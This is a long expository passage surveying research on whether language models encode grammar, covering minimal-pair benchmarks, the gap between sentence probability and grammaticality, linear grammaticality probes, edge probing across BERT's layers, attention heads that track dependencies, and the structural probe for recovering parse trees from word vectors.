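GPT-2 came close to or exceeded the accuracy of individual people on agreement contrasts. It did worst on quantifiers and on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. Warstadt and colleagues estimated from the LSTM's slow improvement with more training text that it would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and negative polarity. That estimate is a poor guide to other networks, since GPT-2 did far better than the LSTM on both after roughly 8 billion tokens. The larger BERT scored 77%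 on islands, compared with 72% for a GPT-2 of similar size trained on over twice as much text. Salazar and colleagues infer that much of the difficulty came from scoring sentences left to right, not from learning by word prediction.

The six newer models score 75% to 80% overall, no better than GPT-2 did. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues divide each sentence's total by its number of tokens, which can help an ungrammatical sentence whose odd word splits into several predictable pieces. But model size has made little difference in other studies too. Warstadt and colleagues found nearly equal scores for GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report about 80% on minimal pairs for both the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. None of these models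 is among the largest of 2026.

A model's average score across a group of templates can hide a shortcut. Four of the filler-gap templates contrast "that" with a question word such as "what". All the models in the original study did fairly well when the ungrammatical sentence had a question word but no gap for it, and failed when it had "that" and a gap where none is allowed. A bias towards "that" would produce the same pattern. Warstadt and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about a rule from any single template.

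### Why probability and grammaticality come apart

Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was extremely improbable when he wrote it, but English speakers recognize it as grammatical. Agreement errors are common enough that the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is more likely to occur than many long grammatical sentences.

A model trained to match real text should reproduce both facts, which raises the question of why comparing probabilities would reveal grammar. Until recently, researchers justified the practice informally, saying minimal pairs hold everything else constant. Hu and colleagues explain mathematically what "everything else" is and when it cancels out.

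They treat a sentence as the result of someone trying to express a message m. Let G = 1 if the person follows the grammar and G = 0 if they make an error. A string s can come from any message, with or without an error, so its probability is a sum over all these routes:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m), summed over every message m and both values of G

Three simplifying assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording. Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε whatever the message. And an error usually yields a string close to the intended one. For a grammatical sentence s with message m, the error-free route dominates the sum. For an ungrammatical string s′ one error away from s, only routes with errors exist. The results are approximately:

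- log P(s) ≈ log P(m)
- log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A depends on how many different errors were possible and on how probable the messages of the grammatical sentences near s′ are relative to m. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m) and leaves −log ε − log A. If A stays roughly constant from pair to pair, the difference in log probability reflects how improbable the error is rather than how likely anyone was to express that message.

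Hu and colleagues show what goes wrong without this control, using the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

On this account, GPT-2 could have the agreement rule and still produce this result. People talk about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they express the one-moon message 10,000 times as often, and that one attempt in 1,000 comes out as "The moon emerge". That ungrammatical string would then be about ten times as common as "The moons emerge", and a perfect model of the text would give it a higher probability. The useful comparison is between "The moon emerge" and "The moon emerges", because both most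 likely express the same message.

### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

They predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because both depend on the message. The correlation was strong in every dataset. It was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, measured by the distance between the sentences' vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model. This is the least demanding of the tests, since almost any theory would predict correlated probabilities for two sentences that share nearly all their words.

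The prediction about human judgements is more informative. If the message cancels out, pairs with larger differences in log probability should also have larger differences in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Hu and colleagues took English examples from linguistics journal articles and Chinese ones from a syntax textbook, all with existing ratings on a seven-point scale. They dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in wording. The two differences correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation fell as the pairs became less closely matched in meaning, as predicted, but in Chinese it showed no clear decline.

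Their remaining prediction concerns sentences that are not paired. If messages vary widely in probability, then mixing all the sentences together should leave the grammatical and ungrammatical ones heavily overlapping. To measure the overlap, Hu and colleagues used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. They tried raw log probability and four adjusted versions. One of the better ones subtracts the log frequency of each word and divides by the sentence's length:

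SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σ log p(wₜ)] ÷ N

No version exceeded 0.75, even though the same models chose correctly in about 80% of minimal pairs.

### The objections of Katzir and Leivada

Critics of language models had already noticed this overlap and drawn the opposite conclusion. In 2024, Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They pointed out that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a matched partner for every sentence differs from people in a basic way.

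Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold could exist, even for a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar. English has no longest sentence, and the probabilities of all sentences must add up to one, so sufficiently long grammatical sentences must be less probable than any given ungrammatical one. They add that a fair test must suit the system being tested.

The reply adequately answers the demand for a threshold, but a model's accuracy on pairs still can't be compared with people's accuracy on single sentences. BLiMP avoids this problem because the people in its validation study also chose between two sentences.

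Roni Katzir raised a more fundamental objection in 2023, writing that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. According to Li and Kim's *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (2026), he supported this with cases where a large model favoured a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one.

Hu and colleagues explain how such cases can arise by comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model could well give the second a higher probability simply because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia. The difference in probability is poor evidence about grammar unless the two sentences express the same message.

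However, this answers only part of Katzir's objection. A researcher can use careful pairs to separate grammaticality from likelihood in a model's output, but this doesn't show that the model itself keeps them apart. Its output is one number that mixes the two. Settling the matter requires other evidence, which researchers have sought by asking models directly and by examining their internal vectors.

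### Asking models for judgements

Linguists usually find out what people consider grammatical by asking them. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did the same with three language models in 2023 and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards answering "yes".

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in the same year, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, that questions of this kind underestimate what models know. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must know the relevant grammar, know what "grammatical" means, and be able to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the same text with the word "grammatical" removed, which would know just as much about sentence structure but could not answer the question.

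In 2024, Hu, Levy and three co-authors wrote minimal-pair partners for the sentences that Dentella's group used, and concluded that models align with human judgements on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella responded that Hu's group held people and models to different standards and so overestimated the models.

The two sides were partly measuring different abilities. Dentella's results are good evidence that the three models were unreliable when asked to judge grammar, which matters to anyone who wants to use a chatbot that way. For the reason Hu and Levy give, they are weak evidence about whether the models had learned the rules. Correct answers would be ambiguous too, because Li and Kim note that training text may include language lessons and linguistics papers, even the BLiMP paper itself, so a model could have read about a rule it does not otherwise follow.

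### Grammaticality in the model's vectors

Two 2026 studies looked for grammaticality inside models by training probes to classify whole sentences. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from books. They made ungrammatical versions by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the ungrammatical versions, using the model's vector for the last token.

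Nothing in this training resembles the subtle contrasts in BLiMP, but the classifier ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for the models' own probabilities. On unpaired sentences from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, it reached an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probability. Probability was still better on ellipsis in all six models.

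A classifier trained on scrambled text might have learned to detect anything odd. To check, Wang and colleagues tested it on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". On these pairs, it was worse than sentence probability at identifying the implausible sentence, which suggests that it responds more to form than to meaning.

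Li and Kim used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took each sentence's vector at its final punctuation mark, averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and subtracted:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After the vectors were centred on zero, the probe classified a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. The probe is a single direction, θ, in the vector space, so it has almost no capacity to learn grammar on its own.

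They computed θ from examples in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP datasets. It succeeded on 13.4% of them in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. Every model but the smallest succeeded on at least 27 datasets. The standard for success was low, since θ only had to do significantly better, by at least 5%, than a probe fitted to shuffled labels. In a later experiment on five of the models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on English was only about 67%.

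The signal appears only once a sentence has become ungrammatical. In the 40 datasets where the word that causes this is known, probes fitted to the vectors just before that word detected nothing beyond noise, while probes fitted at that word or at the end of the sentence worked in all 25 models. The signal is also fairly general, since probes fitted to one type of violation often worked on others. Leaving out all the tests on the same type lowered the average success rate by only about 2 to 4 points.

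In the experiment most directly relevant to Katzir's objection, Li and Kim recomputed θ using grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth. If θ tracked probability, it would now point the wrong way and accuracy would fall sharply. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points.

Grammaticality is less clearly separated from plausibility and similar properties. Li and Kim fitted probes to contrasts in plausibility, factual truth and qualities such as how easily a sentence evokes an image. About 11% of these probes also succeeded on grammaticality, and grammaticality probes succeeded on these contrasts about equally often. Probes fitted to one grammatical dataset succeeded on another 56% of the time. The overlap with the other properties was concentrated in a few datasets.

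To find out whether the overlap could explain the main result, they removed it. If φ is the direction for one of these other properties, the adjusted probe is

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ ÷ ‖φ‖²) φ

which is θ without the part that lies along φ. The adjusted probes did essentially as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction of other grammaticality probes, the ability to classify sentences disappeared, which shows that the method can remove a signal when one is there. In a separate test on sentences that were all implausible, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.06 points compared with plausible ones.

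These results make it hard to argue that language models, at least the larger ones in the study, lack the distinction entirely. Li and Kim go further and say their work settles whether models can represent grammaticality. That claim is reasonable if it means that the vectors separate well-formed from ill-formed sentences by something other than probability. But a direction that marks a sentence as ill-formed does not show which rule the sentence breaks or how its words fit together. Li and Kim acknowledge that they have not connected this direction to any representation of syntactic structure.

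## Edge probing and the order in which structure appears across layers

Researchers have to test probes on particular words and phrases to find out whether a model's vectors record how the words of a sentence fit together. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) introduced a general way to do this, called edge probing, and applied it to ELMo, the first GPT, BERT, and CoVe, a model trained to translate English into German. The name comes from treating linguistic annotation as a graph whose edges are labels, each attached to one stretch of a sentence or to a pair of them.

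### How edge probing works

In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", a treebank links "keys" to "rattle" with the label *nsubj*, for nominal subject. An edge probe receives the two words and has to supply the label, in four steps:

1. The language model processes the whole sentence with its parameters frozen and produces a vector for each word.
2. The researcher marks one or two spans, here "keys" and "rattle". A span can also be a phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet".
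3. The probe pools the vectors inside each span into one, using a weighted average whose weights it learns. It receives no vectors from outside the spans.
4. A small two-layer network takes the pooled vectors and computes a separate probability for each possible label.

Training changes only the parts used in steps 3 and 4. The probe never receives the vector for "cabinet", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "keys" and "rattle".

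The probe is always given the spans and has to choose the label that fits. In the dependency task, it gets a word and its correct head, so it never has to find the head. A probe that labelled every noun before a verb as its subject would be right about "keys" and "rattle". It would also call "cabinet" the subject of "rattle", but the test never includes that pair. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tree can be rebuilt from the vectors, which is what the structural probe tests. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, is different because its examples include pairs that don't.

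### Gains from context

Many labels are easy to guess from the words alone, so Tenney and colleagues also trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors, which they call the lexical baseline. The difference between the probe's scores on the contextual vectors and on this baseline measures what context adds. The scores are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

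| Task | What the probe must decide | ELMo, words only | ELMo, in context | BERT Large, words only | BERT Large, in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | The word's class | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | The type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | The word's relation to its head | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | Person, organization, place and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
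| Core semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other semantic roles | Purpose, cause and so on | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Winograd coreference | What a pronoun refers to when syntax leaves it open | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
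| Relations | How two things are related, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Tenney and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors improve on fixed ones mainly in syntax, and ELMo's results fit this well. Context closed about 69% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on dependency labels, compared with 35% on coreference and 24% on proto-roles. Among semantic roles, the core roles, which depend closely on syntax, gained 19 points, while the others gained about 9. The relation task had the largest gain despite being semantic, but many of its answers follow from a single word such as "caused". Giving the baseline the sentence's words without their order captured over 70% of that gain.

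The contrast is weaker for BERT Large, which closed about 77% of the gap on dependency labels and 65% on ordinary coreference. "Syntax more than semantics" therefore describes the models before BERT better than it describes contextual vectors in general.

A second baseline tests how much of the gain comes from training. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's input layer but replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. This network still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, but without having learned how. It beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement. Testing whether the probe itself learned the labels from its training examples requires other controls.

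Much of the benefit of context came from nearby words. A probe with fixed word vectors that could also use the two words on either side closed 79% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, averaged over tasks. It matched ELMo at labeling phrase types. Longer dependencies are better evidence that ELMo's vectors carry information across a sentence. As the distance between a word and its head grew from adjacent to eight words apart, ELMo's score fell by only 7 points, while the scores of the local and random versions fell quickly.

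### A pipeline inside BERT?

For GPT and BERT, probes that used a learned mixture of all layers scored 1 to 3 points higher on average than probes that used only the top layer, so some of the most useful information was in lower layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used edge probing to locate it. The "classical pipeline" was a chain of separate programs, each building on earlier output. One tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference.

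One of the study's two measures comes from the mixture itself. For each task, the probe learns weights s₀, …, s_L that add up to 1, and a scale γ. It then reads the mixed vector

mᵢ = γ Σ sₗ hᵢˡ

The average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ × sₗ, is the task's centre of gravity.

The other measure uses a series of probes. The first gets only the input layer, the next gets the input layer and layer 1, and so on up to the top. If S(ℓ) is the score with layers 0 to ℓ, then

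expected layer = Σ ℓ × [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] ÷ Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)]

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose the score is 80 with the input layer alone and rises to 90, 94 and 95 as three layers are added. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) ÷ 15 = 1.4. The centre of gravity depends on which layers the probe favours when it has all of them, while the expected layer depends on how early the answers become available.

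Information for each task appeared across the layers in roughly the order of the traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was also concentrated in fewer layers than semantic information. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place, and changed the label to an organization, the team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

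### Challenges to the order

An expected layer is an average over a task's examples, so it depends on which examples the task contains. Most parts of speech can be guessed from the word and its neighbours, while coreference links usually span more of the text. If BERT combined nearby words before distant ones, coreference could have a later expected layer than tagging even without separate stages for syntax and meaning.

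*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compared a Dutch BERT with a multilingual one and looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging. It found that the information was more spread out across layers than the best-scoring layer suggested, and called the neatly ordered pipeline "not completely correct". In 2022, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the earlier probes and argued that the separation into layers lacked conclusive support, and that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain how BERT organizes linguistic information.

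Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, studied 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and found that a similar hierarchy persists in newer models. The order is evidently not peculiar to BERT, but this study also uses probes, so it doesn't remove the doubts about what probe scores measure.

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked for this order without a probe. They compared the direction of each token's vector with that of every other token's in the text, and checked whether the similarity predicted the other vectors' lengths. They call a vector a repelling magnet if vectors pointing the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words such as "the". The correlation between this property and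 word type reached 0.8 in early layers and declined in later ones.

Liu and colleagues also intervened in versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. Setting the strong repelling vectors in early layers to zero cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but largely spared semantic tasks. Removing strong attracting vectors in late layers had the reverse effect.

This is more direct evidence than a probe's score, but the tasks are not evenly matched. Tagging requires an answer for every word, whereas judging whether a review is positive requires one answer per text and can still be done without many of the function words. Separating function words from content words is also much simpler than building a tree, since a short word list would almost be enough.

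### Attention heads that follow relations

Researchers can also study a transformer through its attention weights, which it uses to mix information between words. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel units is called an attention head, a term unrelated to the head of a phrase. The smaller BERT has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total.

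An attention head turns each word's vector into a query q and a key k. The weight that word i gives to word j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(qᵢ · kₗ), summed over every word l

so the weights from each word add up to 1. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each attention head as a ready-made classifier. Given a word, its prediction is whichever other word gets the largest weight. They compared these predictions with dependency trees for the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. For each relation they report the best attention head, alongside the best rule of the form "always choose the word two places to the left".

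| Relation | Example | Layer | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed position (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article to noun | the → keys | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | (hold) keys → hold | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to noun | her → keys | 7 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | to – cabinet | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier to noun | cabinet → keys (in "cabinet keys") | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
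| Subject to verb | keys → rattle | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 7 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The results for articles and direct objects are striking because the attention heads were not trained on trees, and labels were needed only to pick out the best heads. But no single head does well on syntax as a whole, and the result for the subject-verb relation, which matters most for agreement, is among the weaker ones. In other work, whole trees built from individual heads in BERT and RoBERTa did not meaningfully beat simple baselines.

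The locations do not fit a strict pipeline either. One attention head in layer 5 linked expressions to an earlier mention of the same thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a rule-based system. The best attention heads for articles, subjects and objects are in higher layers. The comparison is only suggestive, since the attention head that follows a relation best may not be where the model first computes it.

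To measure what the attention heads encode together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine them. It estimates the probability that word i is the syntactic head of word j as

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ [wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ]), summed over all attention heads k

where wₖ and uₖ are learned weights for the two directions of attention. This probe found the correct head for 61% of words. When the weights could also depend on the words' GloVe vectors, it found 77%, compared with 58% for a network that used only GloVe vectors and the distance between words. With the attention of a BERT whose layers had random weights, accuracy was 30%. Training on raw text therefore produced attention patterns that contain a good deal of syntax, distributed over many attention heads.

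A large attention weight can have little effect on the model's predictions. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention would barely affect the output, and suggest that an attention head attends to the marker when its function does not apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the marker.

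### Building a tree from layer to layer

The pipeline studies give all dependencies one average position. *Derivational Probing* (2025) divides the tree into parts and measures the layer at which each becomes recoverable. "Micro" structures are the links inside a phrase, such as those joining "the", "keys" and "cabinet". The "macro" structure consists of the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as the one from "rattle" to "keys".

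For each layer, the researchers mixed the vectors up to that layer, trained a structural probe to match distances in the tree, and built a tree from the result. They then calculated an expected layer for each part, using the share of its edges recovered as the score. The 50,000 single-clause sentences came from Wikipedia.

In both sizes of BERT, the macro structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested. BERT thus appears to work bottom-up, assembling phrases before connecting them to the verb. Distance may again explain some of this order, because an article is usually closer to its noun than a verb is to its object. In two sizes of GPT-2, the expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together, so bottom-up construction is not a general property of transformers.

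The researchers then tested whether agreement errors were related to when the models linked the subject to the verb, using 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid / avoids spicy dishes". The smaller BERT preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and the larger one in 983. When the smaller model failed, it tended to link the subject to the verb too early, before completing the subject phrase. When the larger model failed, it tended to link them late. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as evidence of an optimal time for linking, but the evidence is weak because the models failed on only 16 and 17 pairs, and the failures pointed in opposite directions.

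### From features back to vectors

A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be extracted, but not how much of the vector is devoted to it. It may also be misleading when properties overlap. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could rely on the identity of the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both problems by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe receives linguistic features and tries to reconstruct the model's vector with a linear regression. They measure its error as

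unexplained variance = squared error of the reconstruction ÷ total variation in the vectors

They then remove one group of features and refit the regression. If the error rises, that group contributed information that the remaining features lacked.

One group, called "lexicon", was a fixed vector of 100 numbers for each word. The other, called "syntax", contained the word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and position, plus the depth of the whole tree and the sentence length. For BERT, removing either group increased the error, and removing the lexicon increased it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors contain syntactic information that word identity cannot explain.

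That conclusion is reasonable for the "syntax" group as a whole, but the group includes word position and sentence length, which are not syntax. Position is part of BERT's input, so it could account for some of the increase. The larger contribution of the lexicon is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 10 in a test on a speech model, about 29% of their contribution remained, so a group's apparent importance depends partly on how many numbers describe it.

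Their speech experiments show most clearly that a property can be easy to extract but hardly shape the vectors. In the top layers of a model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds with some success. Yet removing the features for those sounds barely affected the reconstruction, because almost all the variation in the vectors came from differences between speakers.

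## The structural probe and parse trees as distances

Edge probing doesn't show whether a sentence's whole tree can be recovered from its word vectors. Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested this in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. The distances between words in a tree determine its edges, so the tree could be recovered from word vectors whose distances matched those in the tree.

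Word vectors also encode meaning, tense and much else, so distances in the full space are unlikely to match distances in the parse tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a linear transformation that preserves the tree structure and suppresses the other information.

### From vectors to a tree

The structural probe is a single matrix B with k rows and m columns, where m is the length of the model's vectors. Multiplying a word's vector h by B gives k new numbers, each a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The squared distance between words i and j is then

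d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To compute the squared distance between two words, the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by the matrix B, squares each of the k resulting numbers and adds them up. It uses the same B for every word in every sentence.

Training adjusts B to minimize

Σ over sentences (1 ÷ |s|²) × Σ over pairs i, j |d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where d_T is tree distance and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the tree distance between "cabinet" and "rattle" is 2. If the probe's squared distance is 1.3, that pair adds 0.7 to the sentence's error before the division.

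This is a strict test, because a 25-word sentence has only 24 edges in its parse tree, but the probe's matrix B has to fit the distances between all 300 pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural network probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. They chose the narrower design because it tests the specific claim that tree distance is a property of the vector space as a whole.

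The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree of the distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless the two words are already connected. The table shows these steps for the running sentence, using invented distances. It omits the remaining pairs, which are all farther apart.

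| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance | Link added? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the – cabinet | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The – keys | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| to – cabinet | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| cabinet – rattle | 2 | 1.3 | Yes |
| keys – rattle | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| keys – cabinet | 1 | 1.5 | No, already connected through "rattle" |

The result has four of the five true edges. Its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of a tree's edges recovered regardless of direction and label, is therefore 80%.

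Even a crude method gets a fairly high UUAS. A left-to-right chain, which links every word to the next, recovers "The – keys" and "the – cabinet" here and misses the other three edges, for a score of 40%. The chain scores 48.9% on the Penn Treebank test sentences because about half of English dependencies join neighbouring words.

The score also depends on the annotation scheme. Hewitt and Manning converted the Penn Treebank to Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme that makes prepositions the heads of their nouns. Under that scheme the chain recovers three of the five edges in the running sentence, so scores from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

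### Finding the direction of an edge

Since the head of an edge is the word with the smaller depth, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix, the depth probe, so that the squared length of a transformed vector matches the word's depth:

‖Bhᵢ‖² ≈ depth of word i

The loss is again the absolute difference between the two sides, summed over the words of a sentence and divided by the sentence's length.

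### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the vector distance because this worked better in practice than plain distance, but they did not establish why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They proved that squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly.

Their construction puts the root at zero and gives each edge its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each word lies at distance 1 from its head, in the direction of the edge between them. The running sentence has five edges, so it needs five directions. The coordinates below correspond, in order, to the edges rattle–keys, keys–The, keys–cabinet, cabinet–to and cabinet–the.

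| Word | Vector | Squared length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rattle | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| the | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 |

"Cabinet" and "rattle" differ by 1 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2, which equals their tree distance. "The" and "to" differ by 1 in three coordinates, and the path between them has three edges, passing through "keys" and "cabinet". This works for every pair because, by Pythagoras' theorem, m perpendicular steps of length 1 end at a distance of √m from the starting point. The squared length of each word's vector also equals the word's depth in the tree.

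Plain Euclidean distances between word vectors cannot match the distances in this tree. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree, "The", "rattle" and "cabinet". Each is at tree distance 1 from "keys" and 2 from the other two. To match these distances, "keys" would have to be at the midpoint between "The" and "rattle", and also at the midpoint between "The" and "cabinet". But then "rattle" and "cabinet" would be at the same point, with a distance of 0 instead of 2. Adding dimensions doesn't help, and plain distance can reproduce only trees that are chains.

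Squaring the vector distance uses the smallest power that works for every tree. Coenen and colleagues proved that with any power below 2, the distances in some trees cannot be matched, because a word can have too many neighbours to place them all far enough apart. Powers above 2 also work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a trained network produces them. Coenen and colleagues point out, though, that a network would not need a planned set of perpendicular directions for each sentence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If each dependent's vector were its head's vector plus a random step, the distances would therefore be approximately right.

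BERT's vectors depart systematically from the ideal construction, in which every edge has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to layer 16 of the larger BERT and found that the average squared edge length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of syntax contains quantitative information that dependency grammar lacks. The variation could also come from the probe, since one matrix has to fit all pairs of words and only a small share of them are edges.

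### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained a distance probe and a depth probe on each layer of ELMo and both sizes of BERT. The table shows selected layers and four baselines. The correlations measure how well the probes rank pairs of words by tree distance, or single words by depth, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root identified (%) | Depth correlation |
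| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo input layer (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Input layer averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |

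Vectors without context do worse than the chain, partly because they put repeated words at distance zero. For example, the minimum spanning tree would always link the two articles in the running sentence.

The most informative baseline is the untrained recurrent layer, which has random weights like the untrained ELMo in the edge-probing experiments. The baseline's trees mostly differ from the chain in simple ways. ELMo's first trained layer scored 17 points higher, and that difference must come from what ELMo learned from text. The comparison is less exact for BERT, because none of the baselines was an untrained transformer.

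Depth is easier to guess from the words themselves. Vectors without context identified the root in over half of the sentences, so the trained models' 86% to 89% is less impressive than it looks. The baselines also put an upper bound on how much of the parsing the probe could be doing by itself, although that question needs further controls.

Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in B, which is the number of dimensions in the transformed space. In all three models, accuracy stopped improving at about 64 or 128 dimensions, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024. The tree therefore takes up a small part of the vector space. With 64 dimensions, the probe for the larger BERT has about 65,000 parameters, while a square matrix would have over a million. Sixty-four dimensions are still enough for the tree of a 65-word sentence, since the ideal construction needs only one per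 edge.

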